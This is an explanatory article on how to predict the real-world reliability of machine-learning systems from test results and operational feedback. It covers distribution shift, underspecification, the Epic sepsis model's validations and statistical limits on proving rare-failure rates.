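# Predicting the reliability of machine-learning systems from tests and from operational feedback

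## What a test score says about a system in use

A machine-learning system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from patterns in example data instead of rules written by a programmer. Such systems read medical scans, steer cars, answer questions as chat assistants, and, as software agents, carry out multi-step jobs on a computer on their own. Before release, developers normally run a system on a test set, which consists of examples with known correct answers that they kept out of training. The share it gets right is its accuracy. Buyers, regulators and users want a different number, the rate at which the system will fail once people depend on it. To predict that rate, an assessor can use test results and, after release, records of the system in use.

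### Reliability, robustness and failure rates

Reliability is the probability that a system does its task correctly over a stated amount of use under stated conditions. This definition comes from engineering standards. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines reliability similarly for AI, as performing as required "without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". Robustness is how well a system keeps its performance when inputs or conditions differ from those its developers built and tested it on. A system can have one without the other. For example, a traffic-sign reader may be very reliable in a dry, sunny town but misread signs in snow, a weakness that would go unnoticed there until it snowed.

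A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure, which is the number of occasions on which the system could have failed. The unit of exposure depends on the system, such as patients for a diagnostic model, conversations for a chat assistant, or miles for a car. Twelve wrong diagnoses are alarming among 50 patients but may be unremarkable among 50,000.

A system's average accuracy is easy to confuse with its reliability over a period of use, but the two diverge quickly as the number of tasks grows. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues define the reliability of a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it) as the chance that it completes the next *n* tasks without a failure (*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, 2025). If the model succeeds on each task with probability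 *p*, independently of the others, that chance is *p*ⁿ. At 99% accuracy, it is about 90% for ten tasks and 37% for a hundred.

The chance of completing a series of tasks without error depends on whether failures are independent, as well as on average accuracy. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues limit their definition to tasks that each start in a fresh session, with no memory of earlier ones, and they exclude long conversations and agents. Suppose two assistants both average 99%, but the first fails independently on each task, while the second gets every task right on 99 days out of 100 and every task wrong on the other day. Someone who gives an assistant 100 tasks in a single day has a 37% chance of seeing no errors from the first and a 99% chance from the second.

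### From test to use

A test score carries information about the future for the same reason an opinion poll does: it comes from a sample. If testers draw their cases from the stream of cases that users will bring, the share of successes in the test estimates the chance of success on the next real case, more or less tightly depending on how many cases they ran. The inference holds under three conditions:

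1. Cases in use arise as the test cases did, with the same kinds in the same proportions.
2. The system stays as it was on the day of the test.
3. Whoever judges success in use applies the standard that the testers applied.

Benchmarks, the public test sets on which developers compare their models, rarely come from the real cases a system handles. In the NIST publication *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. As the trade outlet ExecutiveGov summarises it, benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed list of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance over a wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is closer to what a buyer wants, but it still covers only questions similar to the benchmark's, and users may ask about something else. A difference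 between the data in training or testing and the data that arrive in use is called distribution shift.

Keeping a chat service unchanged is difficult. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) counts the model, the operator's standing instructions, the document search, the filters and the routing of requests as parts of the system under assessment. A change to any of them can void an earlier result. Zhao cites Chen and colleagues, who found substantial differences in behaviour between versions of ChatGPT only months apart.

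A system's test score can change with the definition of success. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, 257 programming problems. It solved 47.1% when only its first attempt counted and 49.4% when one success in three attempts was enough. Refusals are harder to score, because a user who needs an answer may consider a refusal a failure, while a user who fears a wrong answer may not. Zhao cites a comparison by Zhou and colleagues in which models that developers had tuned to follow instructions were more often correct and avoided fewer questions, but also more often gave plausible wrong answers. A score that counts only correct answers would show the improvement but not the increase in plausible errors. In use, there is often no answer key, so users have to judge the answers themselves. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' research overlooked some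 of the errors, particularly on difficult questions.

### The mix of tasks

An operational profile is a description of the kinds of task a system meets in use and how often each occurs. An assessor who has the profile, and a success rate for each kind of task, can combine them:

expected success in use = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*s*ₖ

Each *w* is one kind of task's share of use, each *s* is the success rate on that kind, and the shares add up to one.

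A model's reliability in use depends on the mix of tasks it is given as well as on its test scores. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues ran GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on two reading-comprehension tests. It scored 90.9% on BoolQ, which has yes/no questions about short passages, and 55.2% on RACE-H, which has multiple-choice questions at high-school level. If a user's work is 80% BoolQ-like and 20% RACE-H-like, the expected success rate is 0.8 × 90.9% + 0.2 × 55.2%, or 83.8%. If the proportions are reversed, it is 62.3%. The chance of completing ten independent tasks without a failure is about 17% for the first user and under 1% for the second. These mixes are illustrative and were not measured.

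The mix matters more when the model's scores on the two tests are further apart. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0% on the same two tests, so the same change of mix lowers its overall score only from 88.8% to 85.2%.

The 55.2% figure may be wrong, although the arithmetic works with any pair of scores. The table that contains the figure gives the smaller GPT-4o-mini 82.0% on RACE-H and ranks GPT-4o last of four models, but the paper's discussion of its plotted results ranks GPT-4o second on that test.

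Zhao concludes that reliability is a property of a system together with its user. One person can repeatedly trigger a fault that another person running the same program never does. His classic example is Adams's 1984 study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2. So a program with many faults can be reliable, and the number of faults is a poor guide to how often users will see failures.

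Testers are right to choose hard, odd or suspicious cases when they want to find faults, but to judge whether a system is fit for release they need cases in the proportions of real use. Zhao puts most challenge benchmarks nearer to fault-finding, so a benchmark score can underestimate a system's reliability in use as well as overestimate it. Someone who asks mostly easy questions, for example, may see far fewer failures than the score suggests. Testers can partly meet both aims by over-sampling the hard cases and then reweighting the results to match the proportions of real use, provided that they know those proportions and have tested every kind of case that occurs in use.

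Users also differ in what they need. Zhao sketches a proper reliability claim for a customer-support assistant. It specifies the customers and their mix of requests, the version of the service, the unit of exposure (one billing-dispute conversation) and the failures that count, such as materially wrong advice, a leak of account details or a false report that the matter is settled. It then gives a failure probability, which in his hypothetical case is below 2.5% with 95% confidence. Making such a claim is much more demanding than quoting a benchmark. Zhao's proposal is a research agenda, and no one has validated all of it.

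The success rates in the formula are also estimates, and they are rough where testers ran few cases. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues built a hierarchical reliability model, HIP-LLM, to deal with this. It starts from counts of correct answers on narrow kinds of task, such as basic Python problems or data-science problems. Narrow kinds within one domain (here, coding) share a prior, which describes what the assessor believed about success rates before seeing the results. The fewer tests a kind has, the more its estimate depends on results from other kinds in the same domain. The assessor then uses operational-profile weights to combine the estimates for narrow kinds into estimates for domains, and those into an estimate for the whole model. Since few people could defend one exact prior, the assessor repeats the calculation over a range of priors and reports a band of answers instead of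 a single curve.

The layered structure is sensible, but there is little evidence for the method so far. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues had no usage records, so they set the weights by the size of the benchmark datasets, which they acknowledge is no substitute for a real profile. They also ran a simulation with a known true success probability of 58.6%. With small samples, using the true profile instead of dataset sizes reduced the method's error from 1.1–1.5 percentage points to 0.4–1.2. With ten times the data, the true profile gave the larger error. However, for two of the three profiles in that run, the reported medians lie outside the method's own 90% intervals, which suggests a mistake in the figures.

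None of this helps an assessor who knows nothing about the operational profile. Developers can only guess at it until the system is released, when they can start counting the tasks in the usage records. Zhao warns, however, that the records may contain few examples of some important groups of tasks, and that privacy rules limit what anyone may look at.

### Why software testing transfers only in part

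Much of software testing assumes a written specification. A payroll program has a rule for overtime, and a tester can compare each payslip with the rule. Most inputs to a learned system have no such rule, since nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what makes a photograph contain a car. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the training examples are in effect the specification of a learned component, and that specification always has gaps because no one can collect an example of every possible input. Engineers fill the gaps by assuming smoothness, which means that an input between two training examples should get a response between theirs, but some learning algorithms do not behave this way. The available methods of mathematical proof cover only narrow classes of disturbance and do not scale to large neural networks, so verification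 relies on testing.

Testers then have to decide what the right output was. Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues (2023) observe in *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* that testers of learned systems mostly lack a reliable way to know the right answer in advance. The same input can also produce different outputs on different runs. Because people can seldom read the logic inside the model, a tester who finds one failure may be unable to tell which other inputs would fail for the same reason.

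Some older techniques can test a system without knowing the correct answers. In metamorphic testing, the tester changes an input in a way that should either leave the output unchanged or change it predictably, then checks that the output is as expected. For example, a steering system should take a bend in almost the same way when the sky is slightly darker. These checks detect inconsistency, but a model that is wrong in the same way every time will pass them.

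Statistical methods for estimating reliability transfer to machine learning better than methods for checking software against a specification. An assessor can estimate a failure rate from a representative sample of cases and a way to judge each output, without a rule for every possible input. Zhao argues that the concepts of software reliability still apply, but that the modelling is harder. A representative sample is hard to get, however. The National Academies give the example of a novelty detector, which should raise an alarm when an input is unlike anything in the training data. Engineers can test it only on novel inputs they already have, and they cannot check before deployment whether those resemble the novel inputs that will arrive in use.

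### Feedback from use

Some of the information needed to predict a system's reliability becomes available only after release. It comes from operational data, which are records of what the system did in real use, with or without a judgement of whether it was right. NIST notes that organisations often assess deployed systems by continued testing or monitoring, but Chandrasekaran and colleagues found much less published research on testing after deployment than on testing a model by itself.

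Logs are the most plentiful kind of operational feedback. They record inputs and outputs but usually not whether the outputs were correct, so an assessor can learn the operational profile from them more easily than the failure rate. Checked outcomes show whether an output was correct, as when a biopsy later confirms or contradicts a model's reading of a scan, but they tend to arrive late and for only some of the cases. User complaints also give some evidence of correctness, but they are a selective sample because they come from people who noticed a problem and bothered to write. Incident reports describe events in which a system in use caused or contributed to harm, though laws and databases define incidents differently. Near misses are events that could have caused harm but did not, such as a driverless car braking late and stopping just short of a cyclist.

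## Why accuracy falls on new data

Developers usually make a test set by setting aside a random part of the data they collected for training, so the test cases closely resemble the training cases. Once the system is in use, its cases come from later times and other places, and its accuracy is often lower. Researchers have measured this drop in detail for image recognition, and hospitals have measured how well one widely sold medical model performs on their own patients.

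### Three kinds of shift

*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) divides distribution shift into the standard categories of covariate shift, label shift and concept shift.

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs while the right answer for any given input stays the same. Suppose a hospital buys a new X-ray machine that produces darker pictures. The correct diagnosis for a broken wrist doesn't change, but a model that learned from brighter pictures may miss the break.

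Label shift is a change in how often each answer occurs, while the cases with each answer look the same as before. Suppose a model sends an alert for 60% of patients with an infection and 10% of those without one. On a ward where 100 of 1,000 patients have an infection, it sends 60 correct alerts and 90 false ones, so 40% of alerts are correct. On a ward where 20 of 1,000 do, it sends 12 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so 11% are correct. The model is equally good at telling the two groups apart on both wards.

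Concept shift occurs when the right answer for the same input changes. A lender's model may have learned that people with a certain income and debt repay their loans. If interest rates then rise sharply, people with the same income and debt may default.

Each kind of shift needs a different repair. After label shift, developers can often recalibrate the model, which means correcting its probabilities without changing how it ranks cases. Concept shift usually requires retraining on recent data. Real changes tend to mix the kinds, so Rahman and Tabassum tested a rule that does not require telling them apart. It compares each year's data with earlier data, recalibrates after a moderate change if the probabilities have become inaccurate, and retrains after a severe one. On 1.35 million loans from 2007 to 2018, the rule cut retraining-related costs by about 73% compared with retraining every year,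 and the model became only slightly worse at ranking borrowers by risk. The saving may be smaller elsewhere, because they chose the rule's thresholds using the same years on which they measured the result. They also assumed that retraining costs five times as much as recalibration.

### A rebuilt test set

ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, was the main benchmark for image recognition for about a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second test set, ImageNetV2, by following the original procedure as closely as they could.

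Recht and colleagues took photographs from Flickr, the image-sharing site that the original team had used, with a similar range of upload dates. Paid online workers then looked at grids of 48 pictures and picked the ones that showed a given class. The share of workers who picked a picture is its selection frequency. Recht and colleagues mixed some original test images into the grids to estimate the selection frequencies of the old test set and choose new pictures to match. The final set had 10,000 images.

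Every model tested lost accuracy on the new data, typically 10 to 14 percentage points. The best fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the drop in accuracy. Chance was too small a factor to explain it, since a sample of 10,000 images gives a margin of error of about one percentage point. Tuning to the old test images is also unlikely to be the main cause. If researchers had tuned their models to those images over the years, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, because they came after the most tuning. They lost slightly less than older models, and the ranking of models hardly changed. These results don't exclude over-tuning that lowered every model's accuracy by the same amount.

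The remaining explanation was that the new images were slightly harder. To test this, Recht and colleagues drew two more test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled pictures. Average accuracy on the matched set had been 11.8 points lower than on the original test set. It was only 3.2 points lower when they used pictures that at least 70% of workers had picked, and 2.1 points higher when they used the most frequently picked pictures in each class. So a detail of how testers filter pictures moved average accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the whole range between AlexNet's successors and the best model available.

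Each selection frequency rested on the votes of perhaps ten workers, so the matching was imprecise and the new set could have been harder than the old one. That makes the result weaker evidence that models fail on data of exactly the same kind. It is still a warning about prediction, because a careful team tried to reproduce a population of images and missed by enough to lower models' accuracy by ten points, and nobody selects the cases that arise in use to match the test. The extra difficulty also seems specific to models. On CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark that Recht and colleagues rebuilt in the same way, people did about equally well on the old and new images that were hardest for models.

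### Shifts between hospitals, regions and users

The ImageNet experiment tried to keep everything the same. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, instead collected ten datasets in which something changes as it would in practice, such as the hospital, the year or the user. They trained standard models on each and compared performance with and without the shift. Five of the ten show the range of losses:

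| Task | Shift | Score without shift | Score with shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue slides | A new hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Identifying land use from satellite images | Later years, worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Identifying genetic changes from images of cells | New laboratory batches | 39.8% | 29.9% |
| Detecting toxic online comments | Worst demographic group instead of the average | 92.2% | 56.0% |
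| Completing computer code | New software projects | 75.4% | 67.9% |

Such a gap is hard to measure fairly because the new data may be harder in themselves. Even a model that learned from them would then score lower, and that difference would not be due to shift. Koh and colleagues addressed this where they could by training a second model on a mixture that included data from the new setting, then testing both models on the same new data. The satellite and cell figures come from this stricter comparison. The tumour figures compare slides from the new hospital with other slides from the training hospitals, so harder slides may account for part of the 23-point gap. The tumour scores also varied by five or six points between repeated training runs.

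An assessor cannot use WILDS to estimate how often real shifts cause large drops in performance, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets in which performance fell. They left out other shifts they had examined, including several changes of product category or year in Amazon reviews that caused only modest drops.

One of the rejected datasets shows why a difference in accuracy between groups does not prove shift. It contained police stops in New York, and the task was to predict whether a pedestrian suspected of carrying a weapon had one. Accuracy differed greatly by race and location, but training models specifically on the groups with the lowest accuracy did not reduce the differences. Black and Hispanic pedestrians, for whom the models did worst, already made up more than 90% of the stops. Koh and colleagues suggest that the records for some groups were noisier, possibly because of biased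 policing. If so, collecting more of the same records would not help.

Shifts can also compound. In the satellite data, accuracy differed between regions only on images from later years. A tester who checked new regions and new years separately would have missed this difference.

Koh and colleagues then tried three training methods designed to reduce accuracy losses under shift. The methods helped little or not at all except on the online comments, where one that concentrates training on the group with the most errors raised accuracy for the worst group from 56.0% to 70.0%. This was still far below the standard model's average accuracy of 92.2%.

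### Artificial corruptions and real change

Collecting and labelling data from new places is expensive, so testers often alter the images they already have by adding blur, noise or simulated snow. These tests help predict performance in operation only if models that withstand artificial changes also withstand real ones. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested whether they do in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, using 204 ImageNet models and 213 test conditions. They called a shift synthetic if someone had altered the images, and natural if the images were unmodified but came from a different source.

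They first had to separate robustness from accuracy. Suppose one model falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on new data, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still more accurate on the new data, but it lost 14 points and the first lost only 5. Taori and colleagues used 78 ordinary models to work out what accuracy on new data to expect from a given standard score, a regular relation that can also help estimate accuracy in use. They then defined

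effective robustness = accuracy on the new data − accuracy expected from the standard score

An ordinary model scores about zero. A positive value means the model does better on the new data than expected from its standard score.

Robustness to artificial changes barely predicted robustness to ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for common corruptions such as blur and noise, which accounts for about 6% of the variation between models. For adversarial changes, which are tiny alterations calculated to cause errors, the correlation was −0.05.

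There were useful exceptions to these averages. Brightness changes and blur tracked natural shifts better than most corruptions did, although training on them did not make models much more robust to new datasets. Training against adversarial changes helped with the small differences between neighbouring video frames, adding 6.7 points of effective robustness on one test. But it also made the models less accurate overall, and on the same frames they were on average 8.5 points less accurate than comparable models without that training. An artificial test can therefore be informative when it imitates the change that users will meet, but its results should not be treated as a measure of general robustness.

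A later experiment reached a similar conclusion with a wider set of measures. Corso and Karamadian (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, evaluated more than 500 models on three image tasks: recognising animals, classifying cancers and identifying land use from satellites. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, known as CSET, funded the research and published a summary. The five metrics were:

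- accuracy on data like the training data
- accuracy on data that differ somewhat, such as scans from another manufacturer's machine
- the ability to flag inputs unlike anything in training
- calibration, meaning that among cases to which the model gives a 1% chance of cancer, about 1% should have it
- resistance to deliberate tampering

Almost every change to the training process improved only one of the five metrics. For example, adding slightly edited copies of the training images made models more accurate on somewhat different data, but it did not clearly improve calibration or the flagging of unfamiliar inputs. Few changes that improved one metric damaged another, so a developer could in principle improve them one at a time. However, CSET notes that improving every measured quality might not improve an unmeasured one, such as performance in real use.

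### Equal scores from different models

A shift in the data does not fully explain why accuracy falls. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that two models from the same training process often fail in different ways, which a shift alone would not cause.

Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the numbers it starts with. A number called the random seed fixes these choices, so changing it produces a slightly different model from the same data and program. Many such models usually fit the data about equally well, but they may do so for different reasons. For example, if every bus in a city is long and red, one model trained there to recognise buses may depend mainly on shape and another mainly on colour. Both score perfectly on test pictures from that city, but the model that depends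 on colour fails in a city with yellow buses.

Nobody could have picked the better version from the test scores, because they were equal. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models with equally good test scores. This causes problems in use if the models behave differently on new data. More test pictures from the first city would not help anyone choose between the two versions, because both give the same answers on all of them.

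D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. On the ordinary test set, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.1 percentage points. The team then ran stress tests, which check behaviour that an ordinary test does not cover. On heavily pixelated images, average accuracy was 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. At that spread, a copy two standard deviations above the average would get about 24.5% right, and one equally far below would get 14.9%. A copy's score on the ordinary test did not clearly correlate with its score on corrupted images.

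Pixelation is an artificial change, so the copies' scores may vary less under a natural one. On ObjectNet, a set of real photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings, the scores had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, so the average score would barely mislead a buyer. The choice of copy still mattered for individual images. Two copies disagreed on 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of ordinary test images from the same classes. Some of that increase is unsurprising, because the copies were wrong much more often on ObjectNet, and two wrong copies can give different wrong answers.

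The same problem appeared in a medical model that grades retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions that differed only in the random start of the last stage of training. The versions' performance varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of the versions predicted risk about equally accurately for the four familiar camera types, but their accuracy clearly differed for the new one. There were only 287 images from the new camera type, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but a statistical test suggested that it was unlikely to be due to chance alone.

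Koh and colleagues found much less of this variation in WILDS. When two datasets in which they scored only a small subgroup are left out, the scores from repeated training runs had an average standard deviation of 2.6 points on shifted data and 2.0 on familiar data. They suggest that their set-up may have helped, because each training set covered several hospitals, cameras or regions, and they selected models on data from another setting. In the bus example, this would mean training on several cities and choosing the version that did best in another city. A developer can also train several copies and stress-test each before release, although this is expensive for large models.

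### Larger and more broadly trained models

There is also good evidence that models have become more robust as they have grown and been trained on more varied data. In the ImageNet experiment by Recht and colleagues, each extra point of accuracy on the old test set came with roughly 1.1 points on the new one, so more accurate models lost less. D'Amour and colleagues also tested BiT, a larger network first trained on about 300 million other images. It scored 52.0% on ObjectNet and 55.5% on pixelated images, compared with 25.9% and 19.7% for ResNet-50.

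Pre-training a model means training it on a large, general collection of data before training it on examples of the task. In research that CSET funded, this was the most promising way to improve several metrics at once. Compared with training from scratch, it raised an overall reliability score by more than 10% but slightly lowered accuracy on familiar data. Pre-training on images together with text worked best.

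Taori and colleagues likewise found that training on larger and more diverse data was the only approach that improved robustness to several natural shifts. But the gains were uneven. In the best case on ImageNetV2, extra data reduced the loss of accuracy only from 8.6 to 7.5 points, and one network trained on 300 times as many images as usual had slightly negative effective robustness. On a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, extra data brought a gain of as much as 29 points. This may be because the larger training sets already contained pictures of that kind, so the test data differed less from the training data.

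The variety of training data may matter more than the quantity. When Taori and colleagues cut the standard training set to as little as a thirty-second of its size, accuracy fell but effective robustness stayed the same. They caution that more data might improve robustness only in training sets larger than the ones they could vary this way.

Scale did not remove underspecification either. Thirty copies of BiT scored almost identically on the ordinary test, but on images with altered contrast their scores had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, compared with 0.8 for the smaller network. These experiments on image models, from 2019 to 2023, suggest that a broadly trained model will lose less accuracy when the data shift, but a hospital cannot use them to predict how much a current model will lose on its own scans.

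### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a US company that sells patient-record software, released a model that gives each hospital patient a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Evaluations of such models often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that when hospitals tested the first version themselves, the results ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*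 (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier evaluation on hospital inpatients, which found that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of its alerts were correct.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) gives several possible reasons why these results differ from those of Epic's own tests. The model may have transferred poorly between hospitals, and its developers had not used a clinical definition of sepsis to label cases. The model also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a model can score well by detecting that suspicion and still add little to what the doctor knows.

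Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different type of model, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past records. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong and colleagues checked it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, setting the alert threshold in each so that the model would catch 60% of cases:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
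| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded from the analysis | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

This time Epic's figures were fairly accurate, with only Michigan slightly below the range. But a hospital cannot work out from a good AUROC where to set its threshold or how many false alerts to expect. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The estimated burden on staff also depends on how an assessor counts alerts. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and only 2% to 4% of the scores above the threshold came within four hours of the start of sepsis.

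The second version did better than the first at all four systems. On the same patients, the first version had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84, and 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. But all four systems had adjusted the new version to their own records, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from a better design and how much from local data. It also doesn't predict how the new version would perform at a hospital that skips the adjustment. The figures leave out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using scores from that period. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

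Performance also depends on how sepsis is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) trained the second version on local records and ran it on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts. They compared the same set of scores with three official definitions, under which between 2,366 and 5,832 of the visits counted as sepsis. The AUROC was 0.94 under a definition that hospitals use for quality reporting, 0.89 under the research definition used to train the model, and 0.85 under one used for public-health surveillance.

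### When clinicians act on the alerts

A sepsis alert can change the outcome it predicts because staff respond to it, whereas the model's answers had no effect on the correct labels in any of the image experiments. If an alert leads to early treatment that prevents organ failure, the records show a false alarm even though the alert worked.

An alert can also be wrongly counted as correct. The research definition of sepsis counts a patient as having a suspected infection only if staff order a culture, such as a blood test for bacteria, and give antibiotics. If a patient's organs are already failing for some other reason and an alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and give antibiotics, the patient may then meet the definition, and the alert counts as correct.

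Ordinary distribution shift comes from outside the system, as when a hospital admits different patients or buys new equipment. Here the system's own output changes the records. Retraining, a common response to shift, could then make the problem worse. If successful alerts enter the new training data as false alarms, the next version may learn to give low scores to patients like those the alerts helped. A similar problem arises in lending, because a bank that rejects an applicant based on a model's prediction never finds out whether that person would have repaid. Rahman and Tabassum include such feedback among the causes of shift over time.

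Wong and colleagues evaluated the second version while its alerts were live, so either error could have affected their results. Sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels after the hospitals switched over, which is evidence against a large overall effect, although errors in opposite directions could have cancelled out. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by having the software store a score for every patient without showing it to clinicians. Their AUROC of 0.89 under the research definition falls within the range that Wong and colleagues found with live alerts.

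Even in a silent run, doctors' suspicions influence the model's scores, because their orders and treatments enter the records it uses. Dutta and colleagues repeated the analysis using only scores from before a doctor's first order for a lactate test, a common step when a doctor suspects sepsis. The AUROC under the research definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75, but a second measure, which gives more weight to how many alerts are correct, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. Discarding scores from after orders for blood cultures or antibiotics made no such difference. Wong and colleagues made a similar check, using the earliest order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, and found only a small fall in AUROC, to between 0.80 and 0.90. The two teams handled the cut-off differently, which may explain some of the disagreement.

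Silent running lets a hospital measure the model's predictions before they affect anyone's care. To find out whether the alerts help patients, the hospital has to turn them on and compare outcomes with those of similar patients whose doctors did not get them.

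## Why rare failures escape testing

Even if test cases match real use perfectly and the system never changes, a test can miss rare failures. A chat assistant that goes badly wrong once in 50,000 conversations has an 82% chance of getting through a test of 10,000 conversations without a failure. If it then handles a million conversations a day, it will go badly wrong in about 20 of them.

### What a clean test proves

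If a system fails independently on each case with probability *p*, the chance of *n* cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An assessor who has seen no failures wants to know how large *p* could be before such a clean run would be surprising. At the usual 95% confidence, the cut-off is the value of *p* that gives a clean run only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so

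*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/10,000, or 0.03%, at 95% confidence. Over a billion uses, that rate would produce 300,000 failures. The true number could also be zero, and the test results can't distinguish the two. Lowering the bound to a tenth takes ten times as many tests without a failure. The 3 becomes 2.3 for 90% confidence and 4.6 for 99%.

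Medical researchers call this the rule of three and apply it to side effects that did not appear in a drug trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of zero events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. The same question applies to tests of a chat assistant. If the program that grades its answers misses half of the harmful ones, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

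The bound is also only an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. Drug regulators use the rule to assign a frequency to side effects that people report only after a drug goes on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this can make a side effect seem more common than it is. A side effect that never appeared in a trial of 300 patients gets an upper limit of 1%, however rare it is.

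### The limits of testing critical software

Aircraft engineers faced this problem before machine learning became common. An often-quoted requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion operating hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider this reasonable. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

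In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test for very high reliability. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years.

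Engineers can also repair each fault they find and extrapolate from the improvement so far. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's probability of failing on an input fell from 98% to 0.08% as its developers removed faults. If that trend continued, the developers would need to remove 23 faults to meet the aircraft requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

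Running the tests faster than real time helps only with some systems, such as those that act rarely. Flight-control software handles ten or more inputs a second, so ten hours of flight contain at least 360,000 chances to fail. A system that acted only once a month would have far fewer, so in theory engineers could test it to the same standard in 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second.

Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem from the other direction and asked how much a clean record predicts about the future. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence arrives. For an assessor with no initial opinion, the chance that a system with *t*₀ hours of failure-free operation will run for another *t* hours without failing is

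*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, it has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure and a 9% chance of running another 10,000. An assessor who wants a 50% chance that the system will run for another billion hours without failure must first observe it run that long without failure.

A more confident starting belief would shorten the test, but it needs its own evidence. Suppose the assessor requires a 50% chance that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only a thousand. Littlewood and Strigini show that the assessor would need to be almost that confident before testing began. A developer's good record does not justify that much confidence. If a company's methods have produced ten sufficiently reliable systems in ten attempts, the same kind of calculation gives only an 11-in-12 chance that the next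 one will be reliable enough.

They also found diminishing returns from finding and fixing faults. In tests of a military-style command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 time units after the 40th failure and 1,054 after the 130th. Reliability had improved less than fourfold, but total testing time had grown almost twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them removes less risk. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to rule that out by testing is another long run without failures.

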